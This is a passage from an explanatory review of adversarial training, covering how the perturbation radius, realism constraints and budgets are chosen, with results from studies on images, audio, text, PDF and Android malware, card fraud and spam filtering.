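| 8/255 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 80.6 / 43.3 |
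| 12/255 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 73.5 / 36.7 |
| 16/255 | 61.2 / 29.2 | 67.7 / 27.1 | 74.9 / 0.0 |

Under N-FGSM, each increase of 4/255 in the training radius lowers ordinary accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Accuracy under attack falls so steeply that the test attack almost certainly grew along with the training radius. These results therefore show that larger attacks are harder to resist, but not which training radius works best against an attack of fixed size.

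MultiGrad at a radius of 16/255 has the best ordinary accuracy in its row but no robustness. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but loses all resistance to stronger ones. Someone who measured only ordinary accuracy might conclude that the larger radius now reduced accuracy very little, when in fact the training had stopped producing robustness.

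### Changes that no adversary made

Sweeps of the perturbation radius are more useful for judging performance on the learner's later data when the test images differ from the training images for reasons other than an attack. Kireev and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, to CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. An ordinary network classified about 74.6% of the corrupted images correctly. Adversarial training with a radius of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but training with the standard radius of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below the ordinary network's accuracy.

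The best radius was far smaller than the changes the network had to handle. Kireev and colleagues also trained with a straight-line radius of 0.1, which gave 83.4%, although typical corruptions moved the images about ten times as far. This counts against choosing a radius by measuring how far real data move. Training on small changes in the worst direction seems to prepare a network for much larger changes in directions not chosen to harm it. Spammers do choose their direction, so the finding may not apply to them.

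Kireev and colleagues contrast adversarial training with training on random noise. A network trained on noise of one strength had its lowest loss near that strength and did worse with less or more noise. They found no such overfitting with the min-max objective, which lets the adversary use any distance up to the radius.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training can make networks much worse on corrupted images, especially those with fog or changes of contrast. Kireev and colleagues reply that such studies took existing robust networks without adjusting the radius. This only partly answers the objection, because their own networks also did worse than a normally trained network on fog and contrast. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, their best radius raised accuracy on corrupted images only from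 47.5% to 48.4%.

Adversarial training brings both larger gains and larger losses on medical images. Mouton and colleagues trained with TRADES at 4/255 and tested on versions of the images with simulated blur, noise and other faults. The table compares ordinary and adversarial training on two of their five collections and on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training gives the better average when the share of changed images is above the value in the last column.

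| Images | Training radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on changed images | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Kireev and colleagues) | 1/255 | 95.1 → 93.3 | 74.6 → 82.7 | 18% |
| PathMNIST, tissue samples (Mouton and colleagues) | 4/255 | 88.6 → 76.1 | 24.9 → 45.8 | 37% |
| OctMNIST, retinal scans (Mouton and colleagues) | 4/255 | 82.9 → 72.6 | 27.7 → 60.9 | 24% |

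On a third dataset, of chest X-rays for pneumonia, adversarial training did not give the best result on perturbed images. A radius of 8/255 lowered accuracy on unperturbed images slightly more than 4/255 did, but Mouton and colleagues did not compare the two radii on perturbed images. They also tried no radius below 4/255, where the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images might be much smaller.

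These faults are all artificial, but Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) studied a shift that occurs in practice in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*. They trained networks on clear recordings of individual birds and tested them on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, with wind, background noise and overlapping calls. They measured performance by mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high if a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that do not. The radius is in standard deviations of the sound data. The scores below are for two networks on recordings from a nature reserve in the United States, after training with an attack that aimed to raise the classification loss.

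| Training radius | ConvNeXt | AudioProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| no adversarial training | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Performance improved on the unaltered field recordings, so there was no trade-off with robustness here. The perturbation radius had surprisingly little effect on the gain. About two thirds of it was already present at a radius of 0.001, and a 200-fold increase added at most 0.03. The training recipe also perturbs the network's weights and penalises inconsistent predictions, and these may account for most of the improvement. A run with the same recipe and a radius of zero would have shown whether they do.

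Heinrich and colleagues chose a radius of 0.1 on that site and then tested it on seven others. Mean performance rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, less than half the gain at the first site. The choice of radius can explain little of this difference, because every radius had done well at the first site. The gains were larger where field recordings differed more from the training recordings, with a rank correlation of 0.43 for this kind of attack. A second kind, which distorts the network's internal representation instead, gave smaller gains but a correlation of 0.75. With only seven sites, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

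### A separate radius for each image

A single radius allows clear and ambiguous images to be perturbed equally far. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives each training image its own radius, chosen so that no image of another class falls within it. Images with small radii tend to be ambiguous. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) summarises how the radii are updated. After each pass through the data, an image's radius grows by a constant factor if the attack on it failed and shrinks by a constant factor if the attack succeeded.

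A related method, MMA, searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, then trains the network so that a larger change is needed, up to a cap. According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), networks trained with MMA were no more robust under AutoAttack than those trained with standard adversarial training. That paper's method avoids the search by setting each image's perturbation radius with a fixed formula, which gives much larger radii to images the network already classifies safely.

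Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested which images benefit from a different radius. They ranked each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images by the network's confidence in the correct class and split it into 32 groups of four. They then changed the radius for one group at a time and kept the rest at 8/255. Reducing the radius to 4/255 for the four lowest-confidence images raised ordinary accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. Increasing it to 12/255 could trigger catastrophic overfitting when applied to low-confidence images, but for high-confidence images it did not, and it made the network slightly more robust.

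The gain in ordinary accuracy is probably real. The gain under attack could be due to chance, because it is about as large as the 0.44-point variation between runs that *SORA* reports for N-FGSM at the same radius.

Zhao and colleagues built a full method on these results, with radii from 4/255 to 12/255. It reached 59.3% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for TDAT, the earlier method it builds on. It also changes the labels and adds a smoothing penalty, so the radii may account for little of the gain. With their settings, only about eight images at each end of the ranking get a radius other than 8/255. As printed, their formula gives the largest radius to the least confident images, which is the opposite of what they describe and what their tests support.

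Giving hard images a smaller radius fits better with Lee and colleagues' results than with margin-based selection.

For a spam filter, the equivalent of a separate radius for each example would be a separate similarity threshold for each message, which the constrained game could easily accommodate. Shrinking the radius for hard examples may improve training, but the radius then reflects what the network can learn rather than what an adversary can do, because a spammer does not limit changes to a message just because it is hard to classify.

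### Tampered training data

Adversarial training can also protect against poisoning, and this is one case where theory calls for a radius larger than the attack the learner expects. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) showed that the usual radius can fail if someone has already tampered with the training images. Some researchers call the radius a "defense budget" in this setting, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a survey of one poisoning attack. This budget still limits how far each instance may move, not how many are modified.

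The attacker makes each training image slightly easier to classify by strengthening its fragile features. In the two-feature example, suppose it raises the mean of every weak feature from 0.1 to 0.3. In training with a radius of 0.2, the simulated adversary reduces this mean to 0.1, so the weak features still seem useful. On real data, where the mean is 0.1, an attack of the same size reduces it to −0.1 and the classifier fails. The training radius must be 0.3 for the weak features to stop seeming useful.

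A radius of 2ε is always enough if neither the tampering nor the later attack exceeds ε, because any attacked version of an image lies within ε of the original, which lies within ε of its tampered copy. In practice, a smaller radius was enough when Tao and colleagues let the attacker change each CIFAR-10 pixel value by up to 8/255 and tested against AutoAttack.

| Training images | Training radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
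|---|---|---|---|
| untouched | 8/255 | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| tampered | 8/255 | 88.1 | 35.4 |
| tampered | 14/255 | 80.0 | 48.6 |

Tampering raised ordinary accuracy, so a learner who checked only that figure would have thought the data unusually good. Training with the larger radius lowered that accuracy by 8 points, but most of those points had come from the tampering. Tao and colleagues do not report training on clean images at 14/255, so the last row does not show that tampered data with a large radius are better than clean data.

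The attack works only if the attacker controls most of the training set. A network trained at a radius of 8/255 on untouched data had a robust accuracy of 50.6% under a 20-step PGD attack. Robust accuracy was 49.2% when 40% of the training images were tampered with, and 37.6% when all of them were. A learner who trusts most of the data therefore has little reason to enlarge the radius to guard against this tampering.

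## Changes a real adversary could make

A similarity threshold, a movement penalty and a perturbation radius all measure how far an instance moves from its original, but not whether a real adversary could make the change or would gain anything from it.

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) points out that removing a single JavaScript tag from a malicious PDF file may stop the attack from working, although the file has hardly changed. Inserting many instructions that do nothing changes the file a lot but leaves the attack intact.

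Card payments have a similar problem. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a fraud detector that uses the amount of a payment and derived features such as the card's total over the last hour. Suppose the payment is 100 and the total, which includes it, is 1,200. If the fraudster cuts the payment to 50, the total falls to 1,150. A simulated adversary that edits the detector's inputs directly can cut the payment and leave the total at 1,200, which is impossible unless other payments change too. The impossible version is closer to the original, at a distance of 50 instead of 71. Both versions have a cosine similarity to the original above 0.999, so the strictest threshold that Benfield and colleagues tested would allow either. A fraudster with several stolen cards can also switch to another one, which replaces the whole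 card history at once.

For sentences, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day", which loses the meaning by replacing one word. A good paraphrase can keep the meaning even if it replaces nearly every word. Staying close to the original is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for realism.

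### The object behind the features

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an object z, such as a program, from the feature vector x = φ(z) that the classifier takes as input. A simulated adversary usually picks a new vector x′ directly, while a real one has to edit the program into some z′ and accept the resulting vector φ(z′). The difference is small for photographs, because the pixels are the features, but a program generally can't be reconstructed from a feature vector. *DeepTrust* (2025), a paper on detecting Android malware, describes a competition that scores detectors separately on altered vectors and altered apps, since a vector that evades the detector may not correspond to any working app.

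Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements for a realistic change:

- The adversary has the means to make it. Some attackers can add code to a program but not remove any.
- The altered object still does its job, which automated tests can check.
- It looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- It survives any cleaning that happens before the classifier sees it.

*REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on malware detectors, still uses this list. The meaningless HTML comments that Fawcett found inside spam words met the first three requirements, since the recipient never saw them, but failed the fourth once filters began to remove them. A similarity threshold is a proxy for the second requirement and perhaps the third, but it doesn't address the first or fourth.

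Real edits also have side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that transplants pieces of code into Android malware, and a piece chosen to add one feature also adds others. The app's feature vector may therefore move a long way, and they consider a cap on that distance less relevant to such attacks. Using a collection of 170,000 apps, they showed that the attack could evade both a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app. Adversarial training that allows only small movements may leave out these attacks.

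### Sentences that human judges accept

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with near-synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. They asked ten people about each altered text whether the changes preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". The average was 3.28 for an attack called TextFooler and 2.70 for the other. (They avoided asking how "similar" the texts were, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words.)

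In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, which is reasonable given the new wording. Training on the altered sentence with its original label would teach the classifier that it is praise. This harm differs from over-pessimism because the training label is now wrong.

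Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until the judges agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. They also tried minimum similarities from 0.95 to 0.99 for whole texts, chose 0.98, and added a grammar checker. All the attacks targeted versions of BERT.

| Texts | Judges' rating, original limits | Judges' rating, tightened limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, tightened limits |
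|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the attack's apparent power came from changes that the tightened limits exclude, so a learner who trained against the original version would prepare for a far stronger adversary than a realistic word-swapper. But the figures apply only to word-swapping. Morris and colleagues leave open whether an adversary that rewrites whole sentences could succeed more often and still satisfy the judges.

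The limit on individual words restricted attacks more than the limit on the whole text. On the Movie Review sentences, attack success rose from 10.6% to 28.7% without the whole-text limit and to 52.9% without the word limit. The constrained game has only a whole-text limit, so the value of 0.98 can't be carried over to it. The judges approved that value for texts that also met the word limit, and when similarity was measured with an encoder trained specifically to compare sentences.

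A more recent alternative to cosine similarity is to have a language model rate how similar the original and altered sentences are. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) does this on a scale from 1 to 10. The paper describes the same trade-off, in which a higher minimum rating keeps the sentences closer but can make the attack fail more often.

The effect on training was small. Morris and colleagues ran the original and tightened versions of TextFooler on 9,595 Movie Review sentences and added the successful results to the training set. The original produced 7,382 altered sentences and the tightened version 825. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell slightly with the original's examples and rose slightly with the tightened version's. Neither set had a significant effect on robustness.

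The number of examples changed along with their quality, so the apparent harm from unrealistic examples may be partly due to how many there were. Altered sentences made up 43% of the enlarged training set with TextFooler's original output and 8% with the stricter threshold. A random sample of 825 of TextFooler's sentences, matching the size of the smaller set, would have made a fairer comparison. The experiment does show that how far sentences may move and how many are modified are linked in practice, because the stricter threshold left only a ninth as many successful attacks to train on.

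### A similarity minimum and a share of altered texts

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, explicitly limit both how far a text may move and how many altered texts are used. Their attack, A2T, replaces at most 10% of a text's words with near-synonyms. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each word and its replacement, and 0.9 between the original and altered texts. They cite Morris and colleagues for these minimums, although both are lower than those derived from the human judgments. Before each round of adversarial training, the learner attacks the current classifier until the number of altered texts reaches a share γ of the training set, normally 20%. The loss weights altered and original texts equally.

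In a variant, A2T-MLM, BERT proposes any words that fit the context. These words are grammatical but may change the meaning, as when "bad" replaces "good". The variant keeps the 10% limit and the 0.9 minimum for whole-text similarity but drops the minimum for swapped words. The table shows the results for BERT classifiers.

| Texts | A2T's success against the baseline | A2T's success after A2T training | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy after A2T training | Accuracy after A2T-MLM training |
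|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% | 12.7% | 93.97 | 94.49 | 93.05 |
| Movie Review | 20.9% | 13.2% | 85.40 | 85.61 | 83.80 |
| Yelp | 25.4% | 11.5% | 96.34 | 96.68 | 95.85 |
| SNLI | 53.3% | 15.6% | 90.29 | 90.16 | 87.87 |

Yoo and Qi ran the same tests with RoBERTa. Across both models, A2T training raised ordinary accuracy in six of eight cases, while the variant lowered it in all eight. The variant also lowered accuracy in seven of eight cases on texts from a different source, such as Yelp reviews for a classifier trained on film reviews. These results are better evidence than the Movie Review experiment that changes of meaning do harm, because both attacks used the same whole-text minimum and the same intended share. They also show that a whole-text similarity of 0.9 does not prevent such changes.

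The variant protected classifiers better than A2T did against BAE, another attack that takes its replacement words from BERT, but it raised TextFooler's success rate against the Yelp classifier from 55.9% to 67.7%. Resistance to BAE is also hard to interpret, because if an alteration changes a text's meaning, a classifier that keeps the old label is wrong.

Yoo and Qi found robustness gains where Morris and colleagues had found none. One likely reason is that Yoo and Qi generated new attacks against the current classifier in every round, whereas Morris and colleagues generated theirs once.

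Yoo and Qi varied the budget γ from 0 to 1 on IMDB. The most robust classifier came from γ = 0.2, and they concluded that the exact value matters little. But the higher values may simply have had no effect, because they skip any text on which the attack fails. A2T succeeded on only 43% of test texts against the ordinary classifier and 13% after training. If it did about as well on the training texts, the learner ran out of successful attacks long before γ reached 1. On the Movie Review sentences, the learner probably couldn't reach even the standard 20% in later rounds. The budget a learner sets may therefore exceed what the classifier actually trains on, especially under a strict similarity minimum.

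### Features that malware must keep

Tong and colleagues used four detectors to test whether training on altered feature vectors helps a detector resist attacks made with real PDF files. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, record which of thousands of structural elements a file contains. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses the file's content and metadata. One version has numerical features, and the other records only whether each feature is present.

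Their simulated adversary takes a malicious vector x⁰ and looks for the vector x that minimises

f(x) + λ‖x − x⁰‖²,

where f is the detector's suspicion score. This is the kind of quadratic penalty that Brückner and Scheffer used, with λ as the price of movement. The learner adds the resulting vectors to the training set, retrains, and repeats. For the test, a program called EvadeML inserted, deleted and swapped parts of 100 real malicious files, and ran the results in an isolated environment to confirm that they still did harm.

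Tong and colleagues then barred the simulated adversary from changing "conserved" features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. An automatic procedure found 8 among SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 among Hidost's 961 and 4 among the 135 in the present-or-absent version of PDFRate. The adversary could change all the other features as before, whereas the per-feature limits of Zhou and colleagues apply to every feature.

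The table gives the percentage of the 100 files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector.

| Detector | No adversarial training | Trained on unrestricted vectors | Trained with conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML's own files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2 | 100 | not applicable | 96 |
| PDFRate, present or absent | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

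The unrestricted vectors helped a great deal, even though many of them probably matched no working malware. Holding less than 1% of the features fixed closed most or all of the remaining gap for the two structural detectors. It also reduced the harm to performance on unattacked files, which was worst at the low false-alarm rates a practical detector needs. Giving the adversary more freedom worked less well. When Tong and colleagues cut λ from 0.05 to 0.005 for SL2013 without holding any features fixed, robustness rose slightly and performance on unattacked files fell noticeably.

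Fixing an incomplete list of conserved features during training can be worse than fixing none. An expert might first pick the features that involve JavaScript. With only those fixed, SL2013 resisted every attack, but Hidost resisted only 53% of attacks, compared with 70% after unrestricted training.

The strongest evidence for training on feature vectors came from attacks that the detectors had not trained on. Most detectors trained on EvadeML's files had no resistance to MalGAN, an attack that only adds features, while those trained on vectors with conserved features held fixed resisted it every time. Another attack encoded tell-tale keywords so that PDFRate's feature extractor could not read them. The numerical PDFRate resisted 30% of these attacks when trained on EvadeML's files and all of them when trained on unrestricted vectors.

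EvadeML's files were realistic, but they included only the changes that one program happened to make. The simulated adversary searched more widely. It also seems to have had many more files to work with, because Tong and colleagues used only 40 malicious files for the slow EvadeML training, out of 5,586 in the training set. That larger budget could explain some of its advantage.

### Payments whose totals still add up

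Melo and colleagues let the simulated fraudster change only the raw fields of a payment, and then recalculated the derived features. Replacing the card, for example, resets the card's count of recent payments to 1. Sums and ratios are easy to update exactly. The effects of moving a payment in time are harder to calculate, because the move changes which other payments fall within the last hour or day. They trained separate models to estimate these new values and dropped the features that the models estimated badly. Because the remaining values are still estimates, some altered payments may be slightly inconsistent.

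Each change is measured by a cost, based on interviews with fraud experts, rather than by a distance. Disguising the network address costs 3 and disguising the location costs 4. Changing the time costs up to 18, and changing the amount up to 26. A new card number costs 33, and an entirely new card costs 49. The largest changes together cost 100. The learner caps the total, and under a cap of 30 the fraudster can't replace the card.

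Melo and colleagues used about 34 million online card payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent, training on the first 10 weeks and testing on the last 6. They measured how well the detector caught fraud while raising false alarms on at most 1% of legitimate payments. Moderate attacks cut the ordinary detector's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones made it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage but lowered performance on unattacked payments by 4% to 7%, with the largest drop for detectors trained against the most aggressive attacks.

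The kinds of change the fraudster could make seemed to matter more than the exact cap. Caps of 65 and 82 both allow a new card, and training with either gave similar robustness. A cap of 30 protected better against small attacks than the looser caps did, as one would expect if training works best when the simulated adversary is about as strong as the real one.

Melo and colleagues also varied the share of fraudulent training payments they altered and found, as in the image experiments, that a modest share was enough. Larger shares improved robustness faster at first but ended at about the same level, and they reduced performance on unattacked payments more. The researchers chose 5%, which lowered performance on unattacked validation data by about 1%.

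The study did not include a detector trained on directly altered derived features, so it can't show how much keeping the totals consistent helped. The test attacks also followed the same rules and costs as the training attacks, but real fraudsters may find some changes cheaper than the experts supposed.

### When unrealistic examples protect

There is a simple reason why unrealistic examples can work. Let R be the set of versions of an instance that a real adversary could produce, and S the set open to the simulated one. If S contains all of R, then

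max over R of L ≤ max over S of L.

If S contains R, a classifier with a low loss on everything in S also has a low loss on everything in R, even if the rest of S is unrealistic. The drawback is over-pessimism. If S misses much of R, the guarantee no longer holds, and drawing more examples from S may not help.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) compared training on unrealistic attacks with training on realistic ones in three tasks. For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic ones replaced words with synonyms. For botnet traffic (messages from hijacked computers), the unrealistic attack was PGD, which ignored the relations between features. The realistic attack preserved them, for instance keeping total bytes equal to connections times bytes per connection.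 For Windows malware, three attacks altered feature vectors, and a realistic attack called AIMED altered the programs and checked that they still ran. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Task | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
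| News topics | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 75.4 to 76.8 | 95.2 |

The text rows use PWWS, a synonym attack that appeared in neither kind of training. Training on misspellings gave between a third and a little over half of the gain from training on synonyms. Unrealistic examples gave all of the gain from realistic ones on botnet traffic and practically none of it on malware. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples left the malware results flat, and training on misspellings for four times as many rounds never matched training on synonyms.

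Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing where the attacks moved the data. Realistic and unrealistic changes pointed in nearly the same direction on text and botnet traffic, with average cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.97, but the average was only 0.39 on malware. They also divided the distance each attack moved an instance by the distance to the nearest correctly classified instance of the target class. The unrealistic malware attacks averaged 0.02 or less, while AIMED, a realistic attack, averaged 42. A few extreme files probably account for much of AIMED's average, but it still shows that realistic changes can be large.

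The malware result is therefore weak evidence that a lack of realism makes examples ineffective, because the changes in these examples were also tiny. One of the three feature-level attacks obeyed every feature constraint that Dyrmishi and colleagues had specified, and it did no better than the two that ignored them. PGD was also at a disadvantage because it needs gradients, which the random forest detector does not have, so they computed its examples on a neural network instead. The 95.2% for realistic training also comes from testing on the attack used in training, and the PDF detectors trained on a single real attack often failed against others.

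On botnet traffic, training on realistic examples reduced performance more than PGD training did. On Virut, the score for ranking botnet traffic above normal traffic fell from 80.0 to 78.8 with PGD training and to 71.9 with realistic training. On Neris, PGD moved the data only about a quarter as far as the realistic attack did, yet training with PGD protected fully against that attack. Both attacks changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent through one port. As with the corrupted photographs in Kireev and colleagues' tests, small changes in the right direction prepared the classifier for larger ones. The perfect scores need some caution, because a detector that labels nearly all traffic as botnet would also be perfectly robust, and a ranking score does not measure how many false alarms it raises.

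The text comparison depends on a debatable idea of realism. Dyrmishi and colleagues count TextFooler as realistic, although the human judges were on average unsure whether its changes preserved meaning. They count misspellings as unrealistic because a proofreading program caught 87% of them, compared with 7% of TextFooler's changes. But spammers have used misspellings such as "v.ia.g.ra", and the recipient only has to understand the offer, so misspelled words may be the more realistic training data for a spam filter.

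Results on malware are hard to reconcile. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani et al., 2024) attributes this to studies that vary one factor at a time, such as the realism of the examples or how confidently they fool the classifier, or that test against weak attacks. It proposes a framework for varying the data, features, classifier and training settings together. The malware comparison by Dyrmishi and colleagues shows the difficulty, because realism, distance and direction all changed at once.

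Training on realistic examples does not always work either. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) studies detectors that adapt each month as malware changes. Training on altered feature vectors was essential for resisting attacks on those vectors. Training on altered programs gave only marginal protection against attacks on programs, because the undefended detector already resisted them surprisingly well. This training also severely reduced the detection of ordinary malware.

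## Choosing the settings and testing them on later data

Benfield and colleagues compared their constrained model with ordinary logistic regression, their unconstrained 2024 model, and Brückner and Scheffer's model. The constrained model beat logistic regression in every test year on both collections, and was consistently the best of the four on the Amazon reviews. On the TREC emails, Brückner and Scheffer's model generally did worse than the other two adversarial models, except in 2006, and the constrained model's lead over the unconstrained one was smaller.

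These results overstate what a user could have achieved. Benfield and colleagues trained classifiers with all 12 combinations of four budgets and three thresholds, then plotted the best classifier for each year. Someone running a filter in 2002 can't know which of the 12 will work best on mail from 2003.

### Picking the best of twelve

These invented P4 scores show how picking the winner afterwards inflates the result.

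| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Setting A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Setting B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Best setting for each year | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Setting that was best the year before | – | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The best setting for each year beats the baseline by 0.017 on average. A learner who uses the previous year's best setting picks A and then B, and loses 0.02 both times.

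Winning every year is also weak evidence when so many settings are tried. Suppose adversarial training did nothing useful, and each setting had an even chance of beating the baseline in any year. A single setting would win in all eight TREC test years with a probability of 0.4%. If the 12 settings were independent, the best setting in each year would beat the baseline in all eight years with a probability of 99.8%. Classifiers trained on nearly the same messages are not independent, but even with four independent chances a year, the best would win in all eight years 60% of the time.

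The unconstrained model's results suggest that picking its best classifier for each year mattered. In Benfield and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the model generally did worse than logistic regression on TREC up to 2001. In the 2025 comparison, it won in every test year, including 2001. The switch from word lists to BERT vectors may explain the change, but so would picking the best classifier each year. The comparison between models has a similar problem, because a model with more settings to try has more chances to win.

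The sweeps that varied one setting at a time are safer evidence, because each curve uses the same settings in every year. In those sweeps, the median classifier's P4 stayed within 0.0214 of the baseline's.

### Choosing on one period and testing on the next

A fair test would train on the earliest messages, choose the settings on a later validation period, and report results only for the years after that. The baseline's settings, such as the penalty on large weights, should be chosen the same way. The test should compare medians over many starting points, not the best runs.

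Benfield and colleagues' framework has no validation period. They could still run a fair test with their existing classifiers by choosing settings on 2001 data and testing them on 2002, then choosing on 2002 and testing on 2003, and so on. Their budget sweep hints that settings chosen this way might do poorly in later years, since a learner who chose on 2001 would have picked a budget of 10, which did comparatively badly in 2002 and 2003.

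*More Is Never Less* (2026), a paper on Android malware, trains detectors on apps from 2021, sets aside those from January to June 2022 for validation, and reports results only for July 2022 to December 2024.

Grid search on a validation period needs labelled data from after the training period. It also takes a lot of computation. With 12 combinations of settings and 100 starting points for each, the learner has to train 1,200 classifiers.

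This method also tends to choose too weak an adversary if the validation period follows too soon after training. In the earlier example with suspicion scores, spam eventually moves down by 1. Suppose it has moved by only 0.2 when the learner chooses. A simulated shift of 0.2 then looks best, which puts the cut-off at 1.9. Once spam has moved the full distance, this filter gets 8.2% of messages wrong, compared with 9.1% for no preparation and 6.7% for the correct guess, so the learner gains only a little over a third of the possible improvement. Ideally, a filter that will run for three years should be validated on data from three years after its training data, but that means training on older mail.

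Old mail also can't show how spammers would respond to the new classifier, even with a longer gap, because the spammers who sent it were responding to the filters of their own time.

### Known originals and their altered versions

If the learner has some adversarial data in both original and altered forms, Benfield and colleagues suggest setting the threshold δ to the similarity between the two. The reworded scam email in their example would give δ = 0.992. They think such pairs are rarely available, since nobody is likely to hold every earlier version of a spam email, so they recommend methods such as grid search instead.

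Even with several pairs, the learner must choose whether to allow the largest change seen so far or only a typical one. The pairs it finds are probably the least altered, because a heavily rewritten message is hard to match to its original, and this would make the threshold too strict.

Copying the threshold from real rewordings also causes the opposite error, making the simulated adversary stronger than the spammers. The simulated adversary uses the whole permitted turn to approach the classifier's boundary, while a real rewording also turns the message in directions that don't affect its score. Kireev and colleagues found a similar gap with corrupted photographs.

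Pairs also say nothing about the budget, so the learner would need another method for m.

### Raising the assumed strength until performance falls

Zhou and colleagues propose a rule that needs no later data. Domain experts suggest plausible attacks, and the learner uses cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) to find an assumed attack strength that works against these attacks. The learner then raises the strength gradually and stops just before performance deteriorates. The strength can differ between features, so experts can hold fixed the features an adversary can't change.

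The setting at which the rule stops depends on which performance the learner measures. On spambase, as C_f increases, free-range training starts to lose accuracy on unattacked mail almost at once, but its accuracy under a strong simulated attack keeps rising up to C_f = 0.7. The chosen setting therefore depends largely on which attack the experts simulate. If they overestimate spammers, the rule will select too strong an adversary.

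The rule also depends on performance rising to one peak and then falling. In the regression experiment on house prices, the error was low in two separate ranges of the budget, and a learner who stopped when the error first rose would have missed the second range. In the email experiments, the differences between settings are so small that chance could end the search at almost any step.

Zhou and colleagues also recommend some values, including a C_f of at most 0.3 for free-range training. They chose these values from their test results, so the advice has the same weakness as picking the best classifier for each year. On webspam, setting C_f to 0.3 lowers accuracy from 0.874 to 0.760 when there is no attack.

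### Verified data

*Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) assumes that the learner has paid to check a small training sample. In its main example, a health insurer predicts customers' medical costs, and customers falsify their details to get a lower quote. For each verified record, the insurer knows the true cost and the prediction the customer wants. As in Wei and colleagues' regression game, the customer's penalty for changing the details is γ times the squared distance moved.

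The verified sample supplies honest records and the customers' aims, but the method does not learn how much people typically manipulate their data, so the learner has to be given γ, which sets the adversary's strength. Bishop and colleagues tested a range of γ values on the records of 1,338 people, and seem to have given the learner the same γ that they used to generate the false data. When customers wanted $300 off and γ was above 0.5, the method's predictions were at least $120 more accurate on average than those of ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. This shows the benefit of knowing the adversary, but not how accurate the method is when the learner is given the wrong γ.

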